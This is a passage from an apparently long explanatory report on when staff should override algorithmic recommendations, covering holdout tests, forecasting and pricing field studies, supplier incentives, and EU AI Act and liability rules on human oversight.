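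Their worked example starts with a 60% chance of harm if the supplier does nothing:

| | Customer's monitoring | Supplier's safety effort | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Low switching cost | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Low switching cost and strong independent audits | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real companies. In the model, making it easier to leave helps, but strong independent audits help more. They can secure enough safety effort even when customers are completely locked in, because they don't depend on the customer's monitoring. Monitoring falls to zero in the last row because there is no harm left to find, so a customer that rarely checks its system may be either locked in or well protected.

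In the same example, the supplier's combined costs and expected penalties are about 15% lower when switching costs are high. The supplier would therefore prefer locked-in customers. But the model treats switching costs as fixed and leaves out overrides, prices and rival suppliers, so it cannot show that a supplier would use override advice to create lock-in.

### Is dependence the aim?

Showing intent would require something like an internal memo recommending that customers stop pricing by hand because they would then find it harder to leave. The RealPage guidance that the Justice Department quotes is the closest among the cases here, but it describes how to get landlords to accept recommendations, not how to make them unable to leave.

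Advice alone is poor evidence of a supplier's intent, because a suspicious customer could read both "override less" and "customise more" as attempts to trap them. Some suppliers also publicise the risk of skill loss. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and sells coding assistants, promoted the finding that developers learned less when using one.

Override advice could therefore plausibly lock customers in, but it is unproven that suppliers give it for that reason. A customer would learn more from how a supplier responds when it wants to prepare for leaving than from the supplier's general advice. Whatever the supplier's motive, the customer has good reason to worry about dependence if the supplier recommends hundreds of custom rules but refuses to let the customer export them, or discourages staff from practising without the system.

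## Measuring whether overrides help, without relying on the supplier

Even a customer that owns a complete log of its overrides can't tell whether they helped just by comparing them with accepted recommendations, because staff tend to override the system in unusual cases.

Suppose a hotel manager accepts the recommended price on ordinary nights and overrides it when nearby roadworks keep guests away:

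| Average profit per room | Ordinary nights | Nights with roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| At the recommended price | $80 | $50 |
| At the manager's price | Not tried | $60 |

The overrides gained the hotel $10 a room, because it earned $60 on the nights it overrode the recommended price and would have earned $50 by accepting it. The log doesn't include the $50, since the hotel never charged the recommended price on those nights. It does include the $80 a room the hotel earned on nights when it accepted the recommendation, and comparing the $60 with that figure makes the overrides seem to lose $20 a room.

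The same comparison can make a manager's overrides look better than they are if the manager overrides mainly for concerts, when rooms sell at almost any price. Adjusting for season or day of the week helps only with differences the hotel has recorded, and a well-informed override often depends on something that isn't in the data.

### Why experience may not settle it

Staff may use a system for years without finding out whether they should trust it. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically how this can happen. In its model, a machine makes recommendations on high-stakes tasks, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and a human makes each decision. The human learns whether the machine was right only if they decide to act, so a doctor who decides against a biopsy gets no result to check the recommendation against.

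If the machine recommends 100 biopsies, and the doctor performs 60 and finds cancer in 45, the machine was right at least 45 times. It could have been right as many as 85 times, because all 40 patients who had no biopsy might also have had cancer. A doctor who overrides more often has fewer results to learn from.

De Véricourt and Gurkan identify conditions under which the human never works out whether the machine is better and keeps overruling it regularly. In other cases the human wrongly concludes that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* points out that persistent overriding therefore doesn't necessarily come from a dislike of algorithms. A steady override rate also doesn't show that staff have found the right rate. The supplier's records have the same gaps, so even an honest supplier may not know whether its customers override too much.

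### A holdout test, step by step

A customer can fill these gaps by ignoring some of its employees' overrides at random:

1. Before anyone knows which decision will apply, record the system's recommendation, the override the employee proposes and the reason for it.
2. Set aside cases where either choice would be unsafe or unlawful.
3. In the remaining cases, let a computer choose at random between the recommendation and the override.
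4. Wait for late effects such as cancellations, then measure the result the customer cares about, such as profit.
5. Compare the two groups separately for each type of reason.
6. Allow the types of override that help, restrict those that don't, and repeat the test if the system or market changes.

The computer chooses only after the employee has proposed an override, so both groups consist of cases that looked unusual to the employee.

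Suppose managers at a hotel group propose 800 price overrides, and the group applies half of them. If profit per room typically varies by about $60 (the standard deviation, s) and each half contains n cases, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × s × √(2/n)

The results might look like this:

| Reason for the override | Number proposed | Average gain from overriding | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
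| Local event the system missed | 200 | $30 | $17 |
| Price "looks wrong" | 600 | −$12 | $10 |
| All reasons | 800 | −$1.50 | $8 |

The first two rows show that one kind of override helps and the other hurts, although the last row suggests that overrides make little difference. Compared with never overriding, applying all 800 would lose $1,200, while applying only the 200 for local events would gain $6,000. The test costs the group about $3,000 by ignoring 100 good overrides, but saves $3,600 by ignoring 300 bad ones.

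Small customers would struggle to do this alone. A family hotel with 20 local-event overrides a year would have a margin of error of about $53, too wide to detect a gain of $30. Halving that margin would take four times as many cases.

Decisions can also affect one another. If a hotel cuts its Saturday price, some Friday guests may move to Saturday, which makes Friday's price look worse. The group could avoid this by randomising whole hotels instead of single nights, but ten hotels would provide much less evidence than thousands of nights.

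The test covers only the overrides that staff propose. To find the ones they missed, the customer would need someone to review a random sample of accepted recommendations.

### When randomising would be wrong

A hospital should not test overrides by ignoring a doctor who wants to stop a dangerous drug. In other settings, the law may require a person to make the final decision.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes randomising whether the human sees the AI's recommendation. A person still decides every case, so the method can work even where the law rules out automatic decisions. However, it measures whether showing the advice helps, not whether each override does. Withholding a warning already known to save lives would also be unethical.

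*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists other designs. In a crossover trial, each participant works under different conditions in a random order. In a stepped-wedge trial, sites adopt the system one after another in a random order until all of them have it. This design suits a hospital group that would have to introduce the software in stages anyway.

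Researchers have run experiments even in sensitive public services. *Better Together?* (2025) is a field experiment on algorithms in child protection. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, so a single override rate would not suit every judge.

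When random assignment is unacceptable, experts can review past cases without knowing whether a person or the system made each decision. A customer can also plant test cases with known answers, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, but people may behave differently in a test.

### What happened to 60,000 forecasts

Sales forecasts are easier to check than decisions, because you can compare both the original and the adjusted forecast with actual sales. Anaplan, which sells planning software, uses the term "forecast value add" for the change in accuracy. The comparison is less reliable when the forecast affects sales. For example, a shop that orders too little stock because of a low forecast can't sell more than it has.

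In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues compared more than 60,000 forecasts with outcomes at four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often harmed it. Downward adjustments helped much more often than upward ones.

Fildes and Goodwin's *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), an earlier account of the research, reports that adjustments at the three non-retail companies reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. More than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, probably because forecasters were too optimistic about promotions. If these companies had made only the downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin still thought banning upward adjustments would be unrealistic for most companies, and advised making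 them only with better market information.

How often each company adjusted its forecasts is a poor guide to how well it adjusted them. The food manufacturer adjusted 91% of its forecasts. The retailer adjusted only about 8%, but its upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. Its forecasters were estimating how much stock to hold rather than the most likely sales. If the system predicted sales of 500 units, they might enter 550 to avoid running out. Forecast accuracy was therefore an unfair measure of those adjustments, but the retailer had never checked whether they led to the right amount of stock.

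These companies used older statistical software, but the same question applies to newer systems. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied planners' adjustments using 30 million AI forecasts from 2019. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy, according to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*.

*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was switching to AI forecasts. Planners made smaller adjustments as the algorithms improved, but they reacted more strongly to errors from AI than to similar errors from a traditional model. A supplier that starts calling its product "AI" might therefore see bigger overrides even if the forecasts stay the same.

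### Two experiments that measured profit

Forecast accuracy matters to a shop only if it leads to better decisions. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, measured profit at a US car parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended removing slow-selling products from particular stores, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations.

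*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) describes a 12-month test, covering more than 30,000 products, in which a retailer followed its buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable overall, but overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products new to the market.

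The researchers had a plausible explanation. New products have no sales history for the software to use, and the retailer sees little early demand because dealers handle repairs while cars are under warranty. The retailer's buyers can ask the manufacturers about it, since they supply the dealers. Advice to stop overriding would have improved the retailer's average result but worsened its results for new products.

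*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), by the same two researchers and Dayton Steele, found the opposite average effect at a spare-parts chain. Staff could change the forecasts that an inventory algorithm used, and their changes raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation. This fits Marriott's advice to correct inputs instead of outputs. But the two experiments involved different decisions, so they can't show that input overrides are better in general.

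Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Web Appendix* covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, the employees who overrode the forecasts. The fifth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 97% of the net gain from overrides, while overrides reduced profit on some low-margin products. Yet among established products, merchants changed forecasts almost as often in the low-margin half (79%) as in the high-margin half (82%). They could have kept nearly all the benefit with far fewer overrides.

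The appendix also explains how an informed override can make a forecast worse. Suppose the system's forecast is 10 units too high. Cutting it by 15 leaves it 5 too low, which is an improvement, but cutting it by 25 leaves it 15 too low. More generally, if ε is the system's error and η is the merchant's change, the variance of the new error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The merchant's changes add the second term, so they reduce the total only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it. In this experiment, the changes added 2,361 to the variance and the covariance term removed 4,130. The merchants' knowledge therefore outweighed the noise they added, and the variance fell by about 1,770.

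*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared investment advice from AI alone with advice from AI and humans together at a large European savings bank. The results went against the concern that humans would override the AI inefficiently.

### Why Zara's managers cut prices

In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied why managers overrode a pricing system at the fashion retailer Zara. One manager per country set the prices for clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot, which Caro also helped study, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

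In the winter 2010 sales, managers followed 61.0% of the system's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, but only 46.4% in countries where the stores were franchises. Managers often cut prices that the system recommended leaving alone. Their pay rose with revenue, so they had no obvious financial reason to do this. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that managers were following an old habit of trying to sell all their stock, even when selling fewer items at higher prices would have brought in more money.

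Zara first showed managers a measure of revenue, which had no significant effect. It then added the previous year's figure for comparison, and franchise managers' acceptance rate rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the other managers'. The increase was about 15 points among those who had followed the system least, while those who had followed it most began to override it slightly more.

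Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised test. Revenue also improved over the period, but the study can't show that the higher acceptance rate caused the improvement.

### Paying people to check

The bonus experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off* also shows how a badly designed reward can backfire. It tested three pay schemes on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept an AI's answer or work out their own. The maximum pay was the same in each group:

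| Bonus for a correct independent answer | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| On every image | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Only when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonus on every image made participants accept the AI's answers much less often, but accuracy fell slightly. Some participants said they had chosen to answer independently just to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. An employer that looked only at the override rate would have wrongly concluded that the scheme worked.

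With the targeted bonus, accuracy on images that humans classified better than the AI rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. But multiplying overall accuracy by the number of images completed gives only about 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 without a bonus. The targeted bonus would therefore suit an employer that needs to avoid mistakes better than one that mainly needs a lot of work done.

### Who could give independent advice?

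Professional bodies come closest to giving customers independent advice. The International Institute of Forecasters published Fildes and Goodwin's article, and a UK public research council supported the work. Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasters to avoid small adjustments, take care with upward ones and record every reason. In their survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which draws on the same survey, also recommends limiting adjustments, though not to a particular percentage.

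CIMA, a professional body for management accountants, sponsored research at another car parts retailer. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports that managers overrode 48% of stocking recommendations in one product category. Overrides that were probably mistakes made up 38% of all decisions, or about four in five overrides. The article still recommends human judgement for new products and those with volatile demand. It also warns that managers made worse decisions when they gave in to pressure from independent store owners, who often wanted to carry less stock.

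These sources report how often people override, but they don't recommend a rate. Denizci Guillet and Mohammed's 20% rule of thumb for hotels comes closest.

University researchers often depend on companies for data or money. Khosrowabadi and colleagues got data from a retailer and an AI provider, and Garcia and colleagues got theirs from an anonymous corporate sponsor. Large companies, industry associations and technology start-ups have sponsored research by John Aloysius, one of McKinley's co-authors. Twenty-five companies founded ESMT Berlin, where de Véricourt and Gurkan work. A supplier can decide which researchers get its data, although such ties do not make the findings wrong.

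Suppliers' advice can be much more sweeping. Lokad, which sells supply-chain software, calls manual override a "tax" on people's attention, time and money. That fairly describes many small adjustments, but at the spare-parts chain, merchants' changes to high-margin products earned more than full automation did.

Insurers could compare claims from many customers and learn which overrides prevent losses. But like suppliers of fraud guarantees, they would have a reason to favour caution even when it means the customer loses good business. Public evaluators don't have that incentive, but like RealPage's monitor, they don't necessarily publish what customers need.

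User groups could help small customers most, provided the supplier does not fund them or control what they publish. If 40 family hotels each contributed 20 local-event overrides to a shared holdout test, they could measure the average gain to within about $8. Members of user groups may already keep some of the necessary records where the law requires them to monitor their systems. So far, neither user groups nor insurers appear to publish advice on override rates.

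## What law requires suppliers to say about human oversight

Without independent advice on how often to override an AI system, customers depend heavily on what the law requires suppliers to tell them. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties for "high-risk" systems. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, these include systems for hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

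Hotel pricing, rent-setting and customer-service chat are not on the list, so the Act's oversight duties would not usually apply to suppliers in those businesses even if they sold only in Europe. The duties would usually cover software that ranks job applicants.

### How the Act divides the work

The three articles that matter most for overrides are on the European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages. The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the customer the "deployer".

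Article 13 requires the supplier to state in the instructions for use the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and the risks of foreseeable misuse. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect and read the system's logs.

Article 14, which covers design, requires suppliers to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias. Suppliers can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both.

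Article 26 requires the customer to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The customer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if those logs are under its control.

This arrangement gives suppliers considerable power because customers have a legal duty to follow the supplier's instructions. Suppose a bank handles 2,000 loan applications a month, and the instructions require a ten-minute review of each result. The bank needs 333 hours of staff time a month, or about two full-time employees, and the supplier pays for none of it. If the bank skips the reviews, it may be breaking the law. However, the oversight measures a supplier sets must be proportionate to the risk and appropriate for the customer to carry out.

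The Act sets a minimum amount of human checking in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the customer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. If each person independently catches half of the false matches, together they catch three-quarters, but they will catch fewer if the same photographs mislead them both.

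### When the duties apply

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the two main dates, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) includes a later one for public authorities:

| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | New stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software |
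| 2 August 2028 | New high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems already on the market must comply only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A supplier of hiring software could therefore avoid the oversight rules for a while by selling its product before December 2027 and putting off a redesign, even one that would make errors easier to spot.

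The amendment left Articles 13, 14 and 26 unchanged, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But it lets the Commission limit Articles 13 and 14 for some regulated products if other product law gives at least equivalent protection. It also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Suppliers and customers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

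One reason for the changes was that technical standards were late, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) had already set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The draft on human oversight was still open for public comment until 7 October.

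### Does the Act require evidence for override advice?

The Act requires evidence of how well the system works, but does not expressly require evidence of how often people should override it. Suppose a system for assessing loan applications is right 90% of the time, and the supplier tells the bank to review every result. In 1,000 applications, the system makes 100 mistakes. If reviewers catch 14% of them, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, 86 mistakes get through. The instructions must disclose the system's accuracy, but Article 13 has no item for the reviewers' catch rate.

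Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this makes effectiveness the legal standard. Under this stricter reading, a supplier would have to check whether its measures against automation bias work. They see a considerable risk that suppliers will instead treat the duty as a mere notification requirement. A supplier that did so could respond only by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual.

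The draft standard may push suppliers towards testing. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the version from Germany's standards body, has separate clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload, and on cases where a person can't technically intervene in real time. Suppliers don't have to follow a standard like this, but once the EU has formally recognised one, those that follow it are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. So most suppliers will probably do what the final version requires and little more.

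*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that hiring software has an override button and that recruiters have completed a training course. An experiment could measure whether recruiters notice mistakes, for example by planting 100 known errors among 2,000 past applications and asking ordinary recruiters to review them. At three minutes per application, the review would take 100 hours, and the measured catch rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A large supplier could afford this, but recruiters who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

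Proving that automation bias caused a bad decision would be harder. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one decision is rarely enough to establish a bias and that re-enacting the process would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could check records such as the times of decisions. If a recruiter confirmed 120 rejections in ten minutes, an expert could fairly doubt that the recruiter had read them.

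People may also disagree about whether an override was right. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a supplier of hiring software treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the supplier's test. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and the employer may still judge the result fair. The supplier's threshold doesn't bind the employer, which has to apply discrimination law instead. A supplier could therefore produce good evidence that people follow its threshold without showing that their decisions are lawful.

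Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act could encourage too many overrides. It mentions the danger of relying too much on AI but not the danger of relying on it too little, so the safest design for a supplier may be one that leads people to override the AI too often. The resulting errors would harm the customer and could also harm the people affected by the customer's decisions.

### Calling the human the decision-maker

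In Europe, a supplier gains less from saying that a person makes the final decision than under the FDA's guidance on clinical software. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 say that a system can be high-risk even if a human is involved. Systems classified as high-risk must have human oversight.

The law may leave a gap by exempting some systems on the high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, including certain systems that check decisions a person has already made. The supplier itself assesses whether its system poses such a risk. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to an exempt system even if its supplier intends it only as support, and that the exemption sets no standards for the human's role.

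European data protection law is stricter in one respect. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally decides. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

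### Would "always check the output" protect a supplier?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive bears more directly on this advice because it covers compensation for people who are hurt. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the supplier was careless.

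Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider both the instructions and how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. According to the preamble, expected use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

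Suppose a hospital's dosing software sometimes misplaces a decimal point and recommends 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg. The manual tells pharmacists to check every dose, but the supplier knows from its records that they usually approve doses within two seconds. A pharmacist approves 50 mg, and the patient is seriously harmed. The warning probably would not protect the supplier from liability, because the supplier knew pharmacists were not checking and could have designed the software to stop at an implausible dose. Neither the pharmacist's mistake nor a contract that leaves all final decisions to the hospital reduces what the supplier owes the patient.

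A specific warning may help the supplier more than a general one such as "always check". If the supplier states in the manual that it has not tested the software on children, a hospital can choose not to use it for them. A pharmacist with 300 orders can't tell from "always check" which ones are likely to be wrong. A warning may also help the supplier more when the injured person is the user, because a court can reduce compensation for that person's own fault.

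A supplier that compensates a patient can still try to recover some of the money from the hospital, under their contract or national law. A large supplier might therefore pass much of the cost on to a small clinic.

The directive doesn't cover most of the losses in the pricing, customer service and hiring cases. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not for lost profits or discrimination alone. A hotel that follows a bad price recommendation has to rely on its contract, and a rejected job applicant has to use other laws.

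Under the directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, although the supplier can challenge this. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies to a medical device, a patient might therefore win by showing that nobody could oversee the device effectively. Until then, the patient has to establish the defect in another way.

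### Cars that need a driver's attention

Vehicle law deals more directly with what suppliers say about supervision. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Even a car that steers itself well therefore does not count as autonomous if the driver has to keep watching.

The Act creates two marketing offences. The first covers misuse of terms that ministers can reserve for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. The second covers marketing that is likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can safely and legally drive itself. Because the second offence depends on what users are likely to believe, an accurate sentence in the manual would not necessarily excuse a misleading advertisement. In 2025, the government said it planned to implement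 the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a similar complaint against Tesla in 2022 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both features needed constant supervision, and Tesla told buyers so. The department argued that this disclaimer contradicted the names and did not cure the problem.

In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was misleading, but it delayed suspending the company's licences so that Tesla could make changes. Tesla had already renamed one feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid suspension.

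The new wording gives buyers a more accurate idea of their job, but it doesn't show that they can do it. A driver who has watched the car steer correctly for 500 miles may still react too slowly when it makes a mistake. "Supervised" also makes it easier to blame the driver after a crash, much as in Elish's moral crumple zones. Marketing rules can correct people's beliefs about a system, but the supplier still needs to test how well they supervise it.

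The AI Act defines a high-risk system's intended purpose partly by the supplier's promotional and sales statements, along with its instructions, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text. If a supplier advertises on its website that its system rejects job applicants automatically, it will find it hard to argue that it intended recruiters to read every application.

### The case against relying on oversight

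These rules would do little good if people can't supervise AI systems well. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 40 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Some of the policies ban decisions made solely by a computer, and an agency can satisfy that ban by having an official approve each decision. Others stress the official's discretion or call for "meaningful" human input, but Green found little evidence that the usual aids, such as explanations and training, make oversight reliable.

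Green's second objection is that oversight makes bad systems look acceptable and lets suppliers and agencies avoid responsibility. Suppose an agency would refuse to buy fraud-detection software that wrongly accuses 10% of honest claimants, but agrees when the supplier points out that an official will check every accusation. If officials catch only a fifth of the mistakes, the agency now wrongly accuses 8% of honest claimants and can blame an official for each wrongful accusation.

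Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get approval through democratic public review. Private companies have no obvious equivalent of that review, but a hospital could still ask for the evidence before buying an algorithm.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers often add a human to an automated system without specifying what the human is for. It warns that this can combine the weaknesses of people and machines instead of their strengths. It distinguishes nine roles for the human, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, treating people with dignity, slowing a process down and accepting responsibility.

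These roles require different kinds of oversight. A recruiter who is supposed to correct hiring software needs time, as well as information that the software lacks. If the purpose is to treat applicants with dignity, the recruiter may need to speak to them, even if this doesn't make the decisions more accurate. If the purpose is to slow down mass rejections, a compulsory one-day delay could do that without a recruiter. An employer can't tell from the instruction "a human must review each decision" which of these it needs to arrange.

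TechDispatch (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, makes similar criticisms. It lists wrong assumptions, including that human operators have the authority to decide, that they have suitable ways to override a system, and that people and machines work better together.

### What defenders of oversight can reply

Laux and Ruschemeier's analysis answers part of Green's objection. If the law requires effective oversight, evidence that people fail at it shows that the supplier or customer has broken the law. Both then have a reason to improve the oversight or stop using the system. This works only if regulators look for such evidence and don't settle for a checklist.

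Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act assigns responsibility too narrowly. It mentions automation bias only in the supplier's duties, but the causes include workload, training and working conditions, which the customer controls. However clear a supplier makes its warnings, it can't stop a hospital from giving one nurse 60 patients. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read Article 26 as requiring customers to address automation bias too. They want the technical standards to refer to the latest research, so that the duties can change as the evidence changes.

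Another reply to Green's criticism is that people don't always fail at oversight. The child maltreatment hotline's screeners did it well, as did the car parts retailer's buyers when the products were new. This evidence supports oversight where people know something useful, but not a general duty to review everything. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to the vaguest laws.

A power to intervene can also be worthwhile even if people rarely use it well. A stop button costs little, and one good use in a year could prevent a disaster. But having the button is no reason to trust the thousands of decisions made when nobody pressed it.

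### Five ways to change suppliers' incentives

Lawmakers who want better override advice could try several remedies, each aimed at a different incentive:

| Remedy | Incentive it would weaken | Main cost | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of how the supplier is paid | To give advice that raises its own income | Some paperwork | Vague descriptions or bundled fees |
| Evidence for override advice | To make claims that suit the supplier | Testing | Influencing users through default settings |
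| Access to override logs | To control the evidence and make leaving harder | Privacy protection | Logs without reasons or results |
| Shared liability | To warn customers instead of fixing faults | Higher prices and excess caution | Contracts that pass the loss back |
| No penalties for overriding | To press staff to accept | Less control over poor decisions | Extra paperwork or speed targets |

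Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A shop that knows its supplier gets paid when users stop replying has a reason to check how easily those users can reach a person. But the shop must still work out how much to distrust the supplier's advice. Disclosure would help even less for a patient whose insurer owns the company managing their care, since the patient can't choose another company.

Under a duty to provide evidence, a supplier that tells customers to override less would have to show which kinds of override lose money, and how much. Suppliers could avoid this by giving no explicit advice and leaving auto-accept switched on, so the duty should also cover default settings. Suppliers could also run ten tests and publish only the most favourable one, unless they had to register their tests in advance. A small supplier might struggle to pay for the testing, so a regulator could accept tests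 that several suppliers or customers ran together.

Access to logs would let customers check a supplier's claims and take their records to a rival supplier. The AI Act requires customers to keep any logs under their control, but it gives them no clear right to a usable record of every override and its reason. More detailed logs would also create a risk for employees. A hospital could use them to identify useless alerts, but they would also let a manager discipline the nurse who dismisses the most alerts.

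When liability is shared, the supplier's share affects whether it has a financial reason to fix a fault. Suppose a fault in hospital software causes $100,000 of harm a year, and the supplier could prevent it for $30,000 a year. If the supplier pays for 20% of the harm, fixing the fault saves it only $20,000, which is less than the fix costs. If it pays for half, it saves $50,000 and should fix the fault. But a supplier with more liability may also add hundreds of unnecessary warnings, as suppliers of drug-interaction alerts did, or require the hospital to reimburse its losses.

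A ban on penalties would protect employees who have good reasons to disagree with the system. The RealPage settlement does something similar for landlords by forbidding the company to discourage them from rejecting its recommendations. Medicare's rule on individual assessment doesn't go as far, because managers can still set targets. A ban would have to define "penalty". Intercom, for example, charges for conversations that staff join uninvited, and it could call that charge an ordinary fee.

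Employers would still need to deal with people who override badly. If an employee's price changes lose money month after month, the hotel should be able to retrain that person or limit their authority. A sensible ban would stop managers from punishing employees for overriding often, but let them act on evidence of poor results. Gathering that evidence would require the logs and tests from the other remedies.

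### When an override rate becomes a quota

A regulator might be tempted to require a minimum override rate, since the rate is easy to measure and a rate of zero looks suspicious. Suppose an official handles 1,000 cases and has useful information in 20 of them. Each informed override gains $50, and each unnecessary one loses $20:

| Rule | Informed overrides | Unnecessary overrides | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
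| No quota, with good judgement | 20 | 0 | $1,000 |
| At least 5% | 20 | 30 | $400 |
| At most 1% | 10 | 0 | $500 |

The minimum makes the official change 30 decisions that were better left alone. The maximum prevents ten good changes, and is like the limit on overrides that one hotel consultant had to follow. Officials could also meet the minimum with meaningless changes, such as altering a payment by a dollar. That would do less harm, but the regulator could no longer learn anything from the rate.

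The rate is more useful as a reason to test an official with planted errors. An official who misses most of them needs more time, better information or a different job, none of which a quota would provide.
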